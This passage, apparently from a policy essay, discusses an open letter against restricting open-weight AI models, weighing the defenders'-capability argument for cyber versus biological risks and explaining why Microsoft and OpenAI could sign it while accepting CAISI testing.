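They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is more persuasive for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A defender can use a model to find and repair a software flaw within days, but better screening of DNA orders may take months to arrange, and vaccines usually take longer. The letter's case against restrictions therefore applies less well to a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

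The list of signatories weakens the idea that the tested companies share a wish to shut out open models. Microsoft and OpenAI both have agreements with CAISI, and both signed, though OpenAI did so somewhat later than the first group (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Both have commercial reasons to sign, since Microsoft sells the computing power that customers use to run open models and OpenAI has released an open model, gpt-oss.

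Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from banning or limiting open weights in the name of safety. A company can oppose a ban and still support testing, so Microsoft and OpenAI can sign the letter and let CAISI examine their models without contradicting themselves. The two positions would conflict only if a compulsory test, such as the one Hassabis proposes, kept an open-weight model off the American market.
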